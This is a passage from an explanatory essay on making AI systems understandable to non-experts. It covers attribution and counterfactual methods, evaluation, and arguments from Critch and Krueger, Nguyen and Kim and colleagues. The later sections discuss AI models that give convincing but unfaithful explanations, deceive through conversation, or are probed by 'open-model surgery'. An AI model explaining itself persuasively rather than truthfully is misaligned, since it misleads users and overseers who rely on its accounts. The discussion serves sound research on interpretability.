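# Human-machine communication as a research goal: what it would take for AI models to explain themselves to non-experts

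## What it means for a machine to explain itself to a non-expert

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. It exists because nobody writes the rules of a machine-learning system by hand. Developers choose a flexible mathematical form, often a neural network (layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps between them), and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The developers can print every weight afterwards, but they learn little from the list about why the system gave a particular loan application a low score, and the applicant would learn nothing from it.

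A non-expert is anyone without training in machine learning, even if they are an expert in another field, such as cardiology. The recipient of an explanation is the person it is meant to help understand. Some researchers think being understood by non-experts should be a central goal of machine learning, alongside accuracy. To tell whether a system has met that goal, we need to define "explain" and "understand", which people use loosely.

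### Three things that "explain" can mean

Someone who asks for an explanation of an AI system may want to know how the system works in general, why it produced one particular output, or why that output is right. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish "global" knowledge of general patterns from "local" knowledge of the reasons for a single decision, such as a lender's rejection of a particular loan application. They suggest that global knowledge matters more for science and for detecting bias.

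Neither kind shows that the decision was a good one. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* made this complaint in 1981 about a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could turn its own code into English, so a doctor could read that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. The programmer had needed that fact to write the rule, but the program could run without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

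A trained model may have no good reason for its output. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from the 1990s in which researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. One model used readable rules, including one that lowered a patient's predicted risk if they had asthma. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The rule accurately explained the model's output, but it was also the reason not to act on that output. Terminology makes it harder to separate explaining a decision from justifying it, because some authors call any account of a single decision a "justification", even if it gives no grounds for thinking the decision is correct.

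### A worked example: a refused credit limit

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to decide on requests for a higher credit limit. The network takes six inputs and returns a score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves any request that scores 50 or more. One applicant scores 31, so the lender refuses the request. The scenario comes from *Explanation Navigator* by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), a study of explanation through dialogue. Apart from the score and the threshold, the applicant's numbers are invented.

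| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last late payment | 5 | −9 |
| Credit used | 78% | −7 |
| On-time payment rate | 84% | −5 |
| Months since last credit application | 2 | −3 |
| Loans not paid off | 60% | −1 |
| Number of loans | 7 | +4 |

The right-hand column is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to one output. A common method called SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from the average score across applicants, here 52, then introduces the applicant's six values one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The size of each change depends on which values are already known, so the method averages it over all 720 possible orders. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between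 the average score and the applicant's score: 52 − 9 − 7 − 5 − 3 − 1 + 4 = 31.

The applicant can see from the table that the recent late payment counted most against the request and that the number of loans helped, but cannot work out how a change would affect the score. The +4 compares seven loans with what is typical and does not show whether an eighth loan would raise or lower the score.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For this applicant, it might be that the score would have been 50 and the lender would have approved the request if the on-time payment rate had been 90% instead of 84% and the applicant had used 60% of available credit instead of 78%. This is close to advice, but it doesn't show which inputs most affected the original score of 31, and it omits the late payment, which had the largest effect. The algorithm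 searches for the smallest change that crosses the threshold, and which change counts as smallest depends on how its designers chose to weigh a change of one percentage point against a change of one month.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots how the output for one case changes as a single input varies. The software holds five of the applicant's values fixed and varies the sixth across its range. Suppose the curve for credit used passes through 31 at 78%, 39 at 60% and 50 at 30%, so that paying down debt would be enough by itself. The curve for number of loans peaks at seven and falls on both sides, so an eighth loan would lower the score. The curve for months since the last late payment stays flat from month 5 to month 24 and only then climbs. ICE curves do not show which inputs contributed most to the current score, so a reader who took steepness for importance would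 wrongly conclude that the late payment hardly mattered, when it lowered the applicant's score more than anything else.

ICE curves are also less safe as a guide to action than they look. Xuan and colleagues say the curves can answer "what could I change to reach 50?", which is true when a single curve reaches 50, but adding up gains from several curves can give the wrong score. If raising the on-time rate to 90% adds six points alone and cutting credit used to 60% adds eight, adding both gains to the current score gives 45. The counterfactual shows that making both changes gives 50, because changing two inputs together in a neural network can have a different effect from the sum of changing each separately.

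The explanatory scope of an explanation is the set of questions it contains enough information to answer. All three explanations here are local, so the applicant could not use them to advise a friend with a different record. They also don't show whether 31 was the right score. The network that Xuan and colleagues trained for their version of the scenario was 73% accurate, and an applicant with all three charts could not tell whether this refusal was one of the mistakes.

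### What researchers measure

A person who has understood something about the network forms a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that they use to predict what it will do. The term also covers a system's picture of what a person knows. Researchers can't observe a person's mental model directly, so they have to elicit it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) lists ways to do this, including testing people's knowledge directly and asking them why a system might fail.

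Asking people whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing them, but it measures perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand. This can differ from the understanding they can show because people tend to overestimate how well they grasp complex systems, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Mueller and colleagues warn that additional explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding of it. Such material could encourage over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

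Two tests instead require people to demonstrate their understanding. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and a new input and has to predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the true answer is irrelevant, so a person who has understood the pneumonia model should predict that it will rate an asthmatic patient as safer. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how changing the input would change the output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person has to name a change that would produce a desired output. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argues that the counterfactual test is the better criterion. Anyone who can predict the output for every input can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. The credit applicant might know that cutting credit used to 60% would change the output by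 about eight points, which is probably the knowledge they can use, without knowing how the network arrives at 31.

Both tests are less informative in familiar settings, where people can often guess the answer without an explanation. Most people would guess, for example, that late payments lower a credit score. A high mark in a simulation test is therefore evidence for an explanation only if a comparison group did worse without it.

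A recipient can also understand an explanation perfectly and still be misled because the explanation is false. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity first on their list, arguing that an explanation has to reflect the system's real reasoning if people are to trust it. Faithfulness is hard to achieve for neural networks. LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple linear formula to the network's behaviour near one case. Weld points out that a simple model standing in for a complex one necessarily works differently from it, and the recipient has no obvious way to know whether the difference conceals something important. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach note that some explanation methods are also unstable,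 so two applicants with nearly identical records and scores could receive quite different reasons.

Faithfulness becomes a sharper problem still with self-explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that the model itself produces in ordinary language. (In research on education the same word means something else: learners explaining material to themselves.)

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted studies of explanations into three levels, and much later work has adopted their scheme. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. In the credit example, researchers would follow people whom a lender had actually refused and see whether the explanation helped them. The natural baseline is how much a human-written explanation would have helped. Doshi-Velez and Kim had experts in mind at this level, such as doctors making diagnoses, but it also fits refused applicants,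 who have the real task of deciding what to do next.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Volunteers might read about an invented applicant and take a simulation test. This costs less and allows larger samples, but the tasks are somewhat removed from anyone's actual concerns. In other experiments at this level, people choose the better of two explanations, which measures preference rather than understanding.

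Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no human subjects. A computer calculates a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs the explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such scores most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for networks that process language, reserves the term "functionally-grounded" for checks on how well an explanation reflects the model. The term can therefore refer to a count of inputs in one paper and a test of faithfulness in another, even though a short explanation may be false and a faithful one may be unreadable.

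### From rule traces to models that talk

Programs could explain themselves decades before today's neural networks. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antimicrobial therapy, reasoned with if-then rules written by people. A physician could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it replied with a trace of the rules it had used. Such traces were faithful almost by construction, but they were often hard to follow. Swartout printed one from a program that gave advice on digitalis doses, and most of its steps were internal record-keeping, more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run that program and ask questions aloud. They asked about its methods and the reasons for its advice, and sometimes they were unsure what a word meant: one user could not tell whether "stable"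 kidney function included kidneys that worked badly but steadily. Swartout did not address the questions about words, but to answer those about reasons he built XPLAIN, which wrote the advice program itself from a store of medical facts and general principles and recorded how each step followed from them. When a doctor asked why the dose was being reduced, XPLAIN could trace the step back to the medical fact behind it.

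Improving the content of an explanation did not help readers who could not follow it. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) objected that expert systems (programs like MYCIN) could not clarify an explanation that a user had misunderstood or take a follow-up question in context. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of the same project, called the usual product a "one-shot" explanation, because the system had only one way to put each point and could offer nothing more to a user who replied "I don't understand". The project instead had the system plan its explanations and keep the plan, including its assumptions about what the user already knew and the other strategies it could have chosen. If the first attempt failed, the system could use the plan to try another strategy. Moore and Paris based the requirement that systems handle such failures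 on records of people giving each other advice, in which those seeking advice often failed to understand and asked again.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, funded that project. It returned to the subject in 2016, when it announced a programme named Explainable Artificial Intelligence. By then researchers had moved to neural networks, which have no written rules to print, and turned to methods such as attributions and counterfactuals that work on a finished model from outside. Mueller and colleagues are scathing about much of the resulting work. They say researchers typically asserted what makes an explanation good, built an algorithm to match, and never checked whether it helped anybody, while ignoring some forty years of research on that question.

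Large language models then made conversation easy. Developers can use one to interpret a person's question, while separate software computes the attribution or the ICE curve. Such a system is a conversational explainer, which answers follow-up questions about a model in ordinary language. A person can also ask a language model to explain its own output, then ask for this self-explanation in simpler words as often as needed. A present-day language model is probably more natural, more flexible and better at responding to follow-up questions than anything Moore and Paris could build. But their rule for fidelity was that the text of an explanation must come directly from the same knowledge that the system used to solve the problem, and nothing in the way a language model writes a self-explanation guarantees that.

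## The case for making communication a research goal, and the case against

People who want machine learning to aim at being understood disagree about why it should, and the objections that matter depend on the reason.

### The 2019 roadmap

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) sets goals for 2040, with milestones after five, ten and fifteen years. Two American research bodies, the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, released it in August 2019, with Gil and Selman as co-chairs. It includes two sets of milestones for explanation, one under interaction with people and one under machine learning.

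| Due | Interaction with people | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Systems give concise, understandable explanations of learning algorithms, recommendations and their own actions | Algorithms learn accurate models that people can interpret, from data with meaningful features |
| 2029 | Systems compare their options by confidence and risk, and explanations measurably raise trust | All high-risk applications must use interpretable or explainable models |
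| 2034 | People understand a new system from explanations pitched at an untrained person | Systems explain their actions effectively and so cope better with open-ended settings |
| 2040 | People understand systems well enough to build trust in them as they change over the years | Every system can explain its beliefs and its reasoning about specific cases |

Untrained people do not appear in Gil and Selman's timeline until 2034, but Gil and Selman had reasons for wanting explanations well before then. Engineers need them to debug systems, and people affected by decisions about loans or criminal justice have a right to contest those decisions. They also saw that an accurate explanation may not help its reader. A system might explain its prediction that a company in Orlando does not mine coal by citing a rule it discovered, that Florida has no mining companies. An ordinary user may never have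 heard of that rule, even if a specialist finds it obvious.

They consider a model interpretable if someone who has examined it can readily predict its output and how that output would change if the input changed. The two simulation tests measure roughly the same thing. The 2029 milestone uses a worse test, a measurable increase in trust. Gil and Selman mention research in which the length of an explanation alone affected whether people believed a system, so a developer might reach that milestone by writing longer explanations. The 2040 goal for machine learning is more carefully defined because it also requires that users trust a system appropriately and understand its limitations.

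The first deadline has passed, and on a literal reading developers met the milestone for interaction. By 2024 anyone could ask a language model to explain a learning algorithm or its own recommendation in plain words. But the milestone required explanations to be concise and understandable, and didn't mention faithfulness. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), an analysis of how to hold AI agents accountable, warns that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the output, and that a model may make new errors when asked to describe its own limitations.

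The 2024 milestone for machine learning is close to what the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin asked for in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her reasons was that any simple stand-in for an opaque model differs from it, a mismatch Weld also described. She also argued that on data with meaningful features, such as payment records, carefully built simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

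Rudin seems to be right about the refused credit limit in the earlier example. A lender with six inputs could use a points table that applicants add up themselves, and it ought to show that a neural network does better before using one. Her argument is weaker in other cases. People still have to judge whether a readable model's rules are sound, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model shows, and no existing points table can handle a task like conversation.

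Accuracy and readability may also conflict less than people once assumed. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, had AI agents repeatedly redesign prediction models for tabular data, scoring each one on accuracy and readability. Both scores improved together, and the gains carried over to new datasets. However, the reader was a language model, which answered questions about each prediction model's behaviour from a printed description of that model. Singh and colleagues chose a language model because they think agents may come to do most data science. A loan applicant might still be unable to follow a formula that a language model can work through.

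### Comprehension as a safety requirement

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) discuss explanation as part of their concern that AI could cause human extinction. They describe using AI as delegation, much as a chief executive delegates to an employee, and say it depends on three human capabilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do. Control is keeping or regaining command when the other two fail, for instance by shutting the system down. They expect research on comprehension to help with instruction and control without replacing either.

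Their argument for comprehension runs roughly like this:

1. Before developers deploy a powerful system, they should be highly confident that it is safe.
2. To be that confident, they need enough insight into its workings to foresee what it will do.
3. They can't get this insight by treating the system as if it were a person, because AI systems fail in ways that people find surprising.
4. **So:** achieving and keeping a reasonable understanding of AI systems will probably take research aimed specifically at human comprehension.

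The evidence for the third premise comes from image recognition. One team trained a network that classified small pictures with 86% accuracy, then found that changing one pixel could make it misclassify 68% of them. Another team built a toy turtle that a standard network classified as a rifle from almost every angle.

These cases also bear on an objection from the philosophers Alex John London and Maya Krishnan, who doubt that explanation deserves this much attention. London, writing about medicine, points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone knew how they worked. He would likewise ask for good evidence that an AI system is accurate and reliable in use. Krishnan argues that interpretability is usually a means to some other goal, such as detecting bias, and that there are often other ways to reach that goal.

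The image classifier had passed an accuracy test that did not reveal that changing one pixel could change its answer. The pneumonia model is a harder case for London, because checking its predictions against the hospital's records would have supported the asthma rule. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would provide the evidence from use that London wants, and would probably have exposed the problem, but it would have put asthmatic patients at risk. Critch and Krueger add that nobody would want to run some of the tests that matter, such as deploying a system to see whether it overthrows human society. They conclude that developers need formal proofs about a system's behaviour, so their argument doesn't specifically support explanation.

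London still seems mostly right that a doctor deciding whether to rely on software that reads scans should give more weight to a good trial than to a chart of attributions. But a refused loan applicant wants to know what to change, or whether to contest the decision, and the network's accuracy across all applicants is little help with either. Someone who agrees with Krishnan might reply that the lender could publish advice on how to raise a score. But that advice would have to be true of the network, so the lender would be giving counterfactual explanations.

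Critch and Krueger attach a condition to explanation as a goal, which is that its purpose should be "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them". If developers train a system to produce explanations that people find convincing, they also reward it for explaining its mistakes convincingly, which teaches it to deceive. Critch and Krueger would like researchers to separate the features of explanations that people instinctively prefer, such as simplicity, from those that improve judgement. I think this is the most useful point in their discussion of explanation, because it rules out the easiest way to measure success.

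Critch and Krueger say less about non-experts than about the researchers and developers who decide whether to deploy a system, whose understanding matters most to their argument. They discuss ordinary users mainly in connection with a risk they call enfeeblement, in which people grow mentally or physically weaker as machines take over their work, and then mismanage dangerous technologies. To counter this, they propose monitoring abilities such as numeracy and attention span to detect any decline. They also see a danger in explanation research itself, because better tools for understanding AI could let engineers build more complex systems than they otherwise would, and the tools might then fail on the most dangerous ones.

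### What training and testing reward

If understanding matters this much, one might expect developers to produce it anyway. Khanh Nguyen's *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?* (2023) gives a reason to think they won't:

1. Developers train AI agents on numerical rewards or on labels for the correct action, which they can collect or simulate in bulk without involving users.
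2. They test the agents by leaving them to finish new tasks alone, and deploy the one that succeeds most often.
3. An agent can do well at both stages without communicating with people.
4. As a result, the chosen agent usually can't learn from ordinary instruction, express its uncertainty in terms people follow, or ask for advice and use it.
5. These abilities won't emerge unless training and testing deliberately look for them.
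6. Agents need them to be helpful and safe.
7. **So:** researchers should build communication with people into training and testing.

The second premise causes trouble when an agent meets a problem it wasn't prepared for and someone nearby knows the answer. The agent gets no credit for asking in a test of full autonomy, so one that guesses will look at least as good, even if some of its guesses do harm. Nguyen also objects that regular users carry the risk but have few ways to correct the agent, while a small group of people can train and modify it.

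He made an exception for chatbots, which have to converse with people as part of the task. Chat systems now have over a billion weekly users, so the exception covers a large share of the AI that non-experts encounter. The third and fourth premises are no longer true of these systems, because they can't do their job without communicating and a person with no training can instruct them in ordinary language.

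Other parts of the argument still hold. Developers commonly tune chat models on people's judgements of which answer is better. This is still a narrow signal, because it shows which answer someone preferred but not whether they could now predict what the model would do. Tuning on it is uncomfortably close to the training for persuasiveness that Critch and Krueger warned about. Developers also still test agents that write software or operate a computer mostly by counting finished tasks, so the second premise holds best for systems that act with little supervision.

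The success of chatbots also suggests that better models might communicate well without any special effort, which is an objection to the fifth premise. Chatbots' fluency came largely from training on enormous amounts of human writing, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop improving. But while that writing includes many explanations of subjects like photosynthesis and mortgages, it doesn't explain why a particular network gave an applicant a score of 31. A model could therefore become excellent at explaining other subjects without being able to explain itself.

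Nguyen's conclusion is also broader than the case for explanation, since an agent could ask sensible questions and follow advice without anyone knowing how it worked. He gives several reasons why researchers have been slow to take up this broader goal. Maximising a reward is a clear objective, whereas nobody knows what single objective should govern learning from human speech. Experiments with large numbers of people are expensive, and letting the public interact with agents still in development is risky.

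### Agentic interpretability

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose making the language model responsible for being understood. They compare the model to a teacher, whose success depends on what the student understands, and distinguish teaching from knowing how to talk. They define an agentic interpretability method as one that "proactively assists human understanding" over several turns of conversation. Such a method builds and uses a mental model of the user, which helps the user build a better mental model of the language model.

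The definition has three components. Proactive assistance means the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question. Multi-turn interaction lets the person and the model refine an explanation as they go. A mutual mental model means the model keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, while the person learns how the model behaves. The model's picture of the person can be implicit, as when it takes account of an earlier remark that they know nothing about gravitational waves, or it can be an organised record of what they have understood so far.

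Suppose the lender in the earlier example had used a language model to make the decision. The applicant sees that the number of loans added four points and mentions a plan to take out an eighth. An agentic explainer would infer that the applicant had misread the +4, say so without being asked, and perhaps check by asking the applicant what would happen to the score with eight loans. The table of attributions can't do this. Kim and colleagues call methods like the table inspective interpretability, which means studying a model's inputs, outputs and internals without its cooperation.

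Their case for the agentic approach goes something like this:

1. Language models are advancing so fast that, without major breakthroughs, human understanding of them risks falling behind.
2. Human understanding of these systems is valuable in itself, as well as for what people can do with it.
3. Language models can hold a coherent conversation, and for now they are largely cooperative.
4. **So:** researchers should get models to help people understand them, and should start while the models still cooperate.

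The second premise is unusual because most work on interpretability treats an explanation as a means to another end, such as debugging a model or deciding whether to trust it. Kim and colleagues say that in agentic interpretability, the process of improving human understanding is valuable in itself. They think lay people are especially at risk of being left behind, because opaque technologies have often deepened social divisions or shut people out.

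But exclusion is a bad consequence of not understanding, so it doesn't show that understanding has value in itself. A better test would be an applicant who understands a refusal perfectly and can do nothing about it. Some people would say the applicant has still gained something that matters, and others would say the explanation wasted the applicant's time. Kim and colleagues don't argue for either view. Their worked examples also concern specialists: developers improving a model, researchers probing its internals, and chess players learning ideas from a machine, an example that builds on a study of grandmasters. The claim about lay people may well be correct, but the paper gives it little support.

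### Deception, gaps and missing records

One worry is that a deceptive model would use the conversation to mislead. Kim and colleagues largely accept this, saying that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool for a model that deceives successfully and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. Their call to start soon depends on their judgement in mid-2025 that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception.

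They do suggest one way to put a deceptive model under pressure, which they call open-model surgery and compare to awake brain surgery, where surgeons talk to the patient. Researchers would talk to a model while interfering with its internals, for example by disabling a connection or amplifying a signal, and ask it to explain what had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with what the intervention revealed. This is a proposal rather than an experiment, and only specialists with access to the model's internals could try it, so non-experts would have to rely on the specialists' checks.

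A conversation can also leave things out because it covers only what comes up, and Kim and colleagues concede that it is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model. This may not matter much for many non-experts, since someone whose credit limit request was refused needs answers to only a handful of questions. Inspective methods aren't complete in practice either. Neel Nanda, a co-author who leads Google DeepMind's work on tracing behaviour to a model's internal mechanisms, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the hope of fully understanding a model hasn't really worked out. He doubts that such work will provide the robust guarantees some people want from it.

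The lack of a shared record is harder to dismiss. A table of attributions is the same for everyone, so people can criticise it together. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* objects that the result of agentic interpretability depends on how the conversation went, which makes it difficult to reproduce or compare with another. This dependence also complicates evaluation, because the person being taught is part of the method. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, and that people can help correct it.

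A written summary would give the applicant a document to keep, but two applicants' summaries would not be comparable, since the applicants might have asked about different things. A summary of a false explanation would also be false. A regulator who wanted to know whether a lender treated two people alike would do better to apply the same inspective method to both.

### The discussion under the forum post

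In June 2025, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues presented the idea from their paper *Agentic Interpretability* to an online forum of AI safety researchers, describing it as a strategy against gradual disempowerment. The worry is that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, without any AI seizing power, as machines become competitive alternatives to them in work, decision-making and culture. They hoped that people who understood AI systems would not simply defer to those systems.

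One commenter thought this misunderstood the problem. In the scenario, people and AI systems both understand what is happening, but incentives drive it anyway. A model that explained the process well would not change those incentives. Someone replied that agentic interpretability was not an answer to disempowerment but would help, by narrowing the gap between work that agents do alone and work that a human understands. The objection seems right but incomplete. A firm that saves money by leaving people out will not bring them back just because its software explains itself better, though better explanations would make it cheaper to keep them involved.

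In a comment, one of the five authors was noticeably less enthusiastic than the paper. They credited the idea mainly to Kim, had no current plans to work on it, and guessed that its advantage was not in dealing with deceptive systems. They did see value in trying simple things first. In internal experiments, careful prompting had often solved a problem without more elaborate tools. They wanted a rigorous science of when asking a model works, partly to show where other methods add anything.

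The same author warned that the method is risky, because a model that builds a better picture of human psychology may get better at deceiving people as well as explaining things to them. They would hesitate to recommend such techniques as standard practice until there were better solutions to deception. But they expected companies to use something similar anyway, so they wanted research on how it affects a model's tendency and ability to deceive.

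Another commenter asked how the AI was supposed to get a good model of itself. The reply was about how people build mental models of each other, as colleagues or as teachers and students. The commenter found this interesting but pointed out that they had asked about the machine's knowledge of itself.

Kim and colleagues write that models do not know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can speak fluently without being able to teach the rules of their language. A model may handle long documents badly and not know to mention it. They suggest that a person and the model could work out such patterns together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and asking the model what it would do. Its answers would be easier to check than an account of its reasons, because anyone with access to the model can run the hypothetical case and see whether the prediction was right.

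## Theories of explanation as communication

Under the proposal for agentic interpretability, a person and a model would work out a pattern together, which is close to what people do when they explain things to each other. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this kind of explanation for decades, and many AI researchers know their work mainly through one long review.

### What people do when they explain

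In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers had missed. The best known is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which philosophers call the foil.

The applicant from the earlier example, whose request for a higher credit limit scored 31, could have several foils in mind. "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" needs a counterfactual explanation, while "Why did the lender refuse me and approve my sister?" needs a comparison of the two records. A table of SHAP contributions uses a different foil, the average score of 52, which the applicant probably wasn't asking about.

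Contrast can make the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, repeats the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that an explainer only has to understand the difference between the fact and the foil, not every cause of the fact. If the person asking doesn't state a foil, Miller suggests assuming a normal case. A program that tells a patient they have glaucoma could compare them with a typical person without it.

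People also select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and they choose with the listener in mind. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner (actually a researcher) who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants changed their explanations to suit the partner, citing an unusual factor they thought the partner hadn't heard of.

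People rarely find a statistical generalisation satisfying unless it comes with a cause, and this finding is awkward for machine learning. For example, "most applicants with records like yours fall behind on payments" would leave the applicant asking why.

Miller's remaining finding is that explanations are social: people present them as part of a conversation, relative to what they think the other person believes. He takes this mainly from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who separated working out a cause from presenting it to somebody. Hilton thought the presentation should follow the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation:

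- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The trace from the digitalis program in the 1980s, which consisted mostly of internal record-keeping, satisfied quality and broke the other three.

Grice also noticed that listeners infer things that the speaker hasn't said. If someone asks about the food at a party and hears that it was "certainly healthy", they conclude that it wasn't very nice. Listeners can also draw inferences from irrelevant information. The psychologists Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student named David studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because people assumed that the facts were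 there for a reason. In a follow-up study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been chosen at random from David's history, and the effect disappeared.

If the same thing happens with software, a table of all six inputs will make the late payment look less important than it was. Miller concludes that an explainer should choose which causes to include instead of presenting the whole chain.

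AI researchers took up some of these ideas more readily than others. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), the point about contrast inspired many of them to work on counterfactual explanations, while the points about selection and conversation call for interactive systems. One approach, model reconciliation, does start from the recipient's beliefs. Researchers developed it for robots and other systems that make plans. The system compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the person's model, then looks for a small set of corrections that would reconcile the two. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) counts this as contrastive, with any plan the person might have expected as the foil. Miller disagrees because, in the social-science sense, the person asking has to supply the foil. His objection seems fair, but correcting a false belief the person never mentioned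 is still useful.

### Checking that the other person has followed

Grice's maxims are advice to the speaker, who still has to find out whether the listener understood. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people do this and called the process grounding. On his account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when both people share the belief that the listener has understood what was said well enough for their present purpose.

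Listeners constantly give evidence of whether they understand. A nod is weak evidence, a sensible follow-up question is stronger, and putting the point in their own words is stronger still. How much they need to understand depends on their purpose. An applicant who wants to know which bill to pay first needs to understand less than one who plans to contest the refusal.

Most studies of perceived understanding rely on people's own indication that they understood. Miller describes a more demanding procedure proposed by the philosopher Douglas Walton, called an examination dialogue, in which the explainer tests the recipient's understanding before the conversation ends. The explainer asks new questions because a person can repeat an explanation without having understood it. Walton also added a rule for ending the dialogue on practical grounds, since a recipient could keep asking for explanations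 forever.

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, think that even this gives the recipient too small a role. They object to systems that personalise an explanation by looking up someone's role and expertise beforehand, because a person's understanding changes during the conversation. They argue that the two parties build the explanation together and jointly decide what needs explaining. For example, if an algorithm recommends an odd combination of training courses to a jobseeker, they may want to know the reasons or may want help deciding whether to ignore the advice, and they may not know which until they start talking.

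Their framework gives the explainer two jobs, monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means looking for signs of what the recipient has and hasn't understood. Scaffolding, a term from research on how children learn, means giving support that fits the person's current level and withdrawing it as they improve. Other researchers have written protocols for two-way intelligibility, in which a person and a machine can each accept or dispute the other's explanation.

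Rohlfing and colleagues drew on research into human conversation and development to propose a framework for designing systems, but their paper does not test it. The framework describes well what the one-shot expert systems lacked. However, it can't make up for unfaithful explanations, since a person and a system can reach a shared understanding of something false.

### Explanation as a guessing game

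Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reduce communication to something that can go on a scoreboard. A classifier reads a text, such as a film review, and labels it positive or negative. An explainer sees the text and the label and sends a message, which is a set of words from the text in no particular order. A "layperson" sees only that message and guesses the label. The score is the communication success rate:

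CSR = (1/N) · Σ [C(xₙ) = L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ)))]

Here C(xₙ) is the classifier's label for the nth text, E produces the message and L makes the guess. The square brackets equal 1 when the guess matches the label and 0 when it doesn't, so the rate is the fraction of the N texts on which the layperson guessed the classifier's label. As in forward simulation, the layperson has to match the classifier even where the classifier is wrong.

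The layperson can be a human or a simple program. With a program, longer messages helped up to a point and then hurt. A layperson who receives every word of a review is just classifying the review again, and the message doesn't show what the classifier relied on.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a program layperson together to raise the score. The pair could invent a code, for example by using "the" for positive reviews and "of" for negative ones. To prevent this, the researchers banned such common words and, by the end of training, hid the classifier's label from the explainer 80% of the time. They also rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state.

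They then gave messages from 200 texts per task to two human annotators. On film reviews, the annotators recovered the classifier's label 96.75% of the time from an average of fewer than three words. With the best of the other explainers for the same classifier, they recovered it 89.25% of the time. The other task was to decide how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The layperson saw one sentence in full and a few words from the other. With the jointly trained explainer, the program layperson scored 93.5%, but the humans scored 58%, lower than they did with any other explainer of that classifier.

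The two programs seem to have come to use words in a way that people don't, despite the precautions. Treviso and Martins would not have seen this from the score if they had tested the explanations only on a program.

Even a high score from humans has limited meaning, because the explainer has access to the answer that the layperson has to guess. If a lender's explainer could send any message, it could send "refused" every time the network refused someone. It would get a perfect score, but no applicant could predict what the network would do with a different record.

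### What a listener reads into an omission

People interpret a message partly by considering why the speaker chose it over another, while a program that adds up words takes it at face value. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) gives an example with three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. Suppose a speaker has to pick out a face with one word and says "glasses". Two faces fit, but a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", so a thoughtful listener chooses the face with glasses and a moustache.

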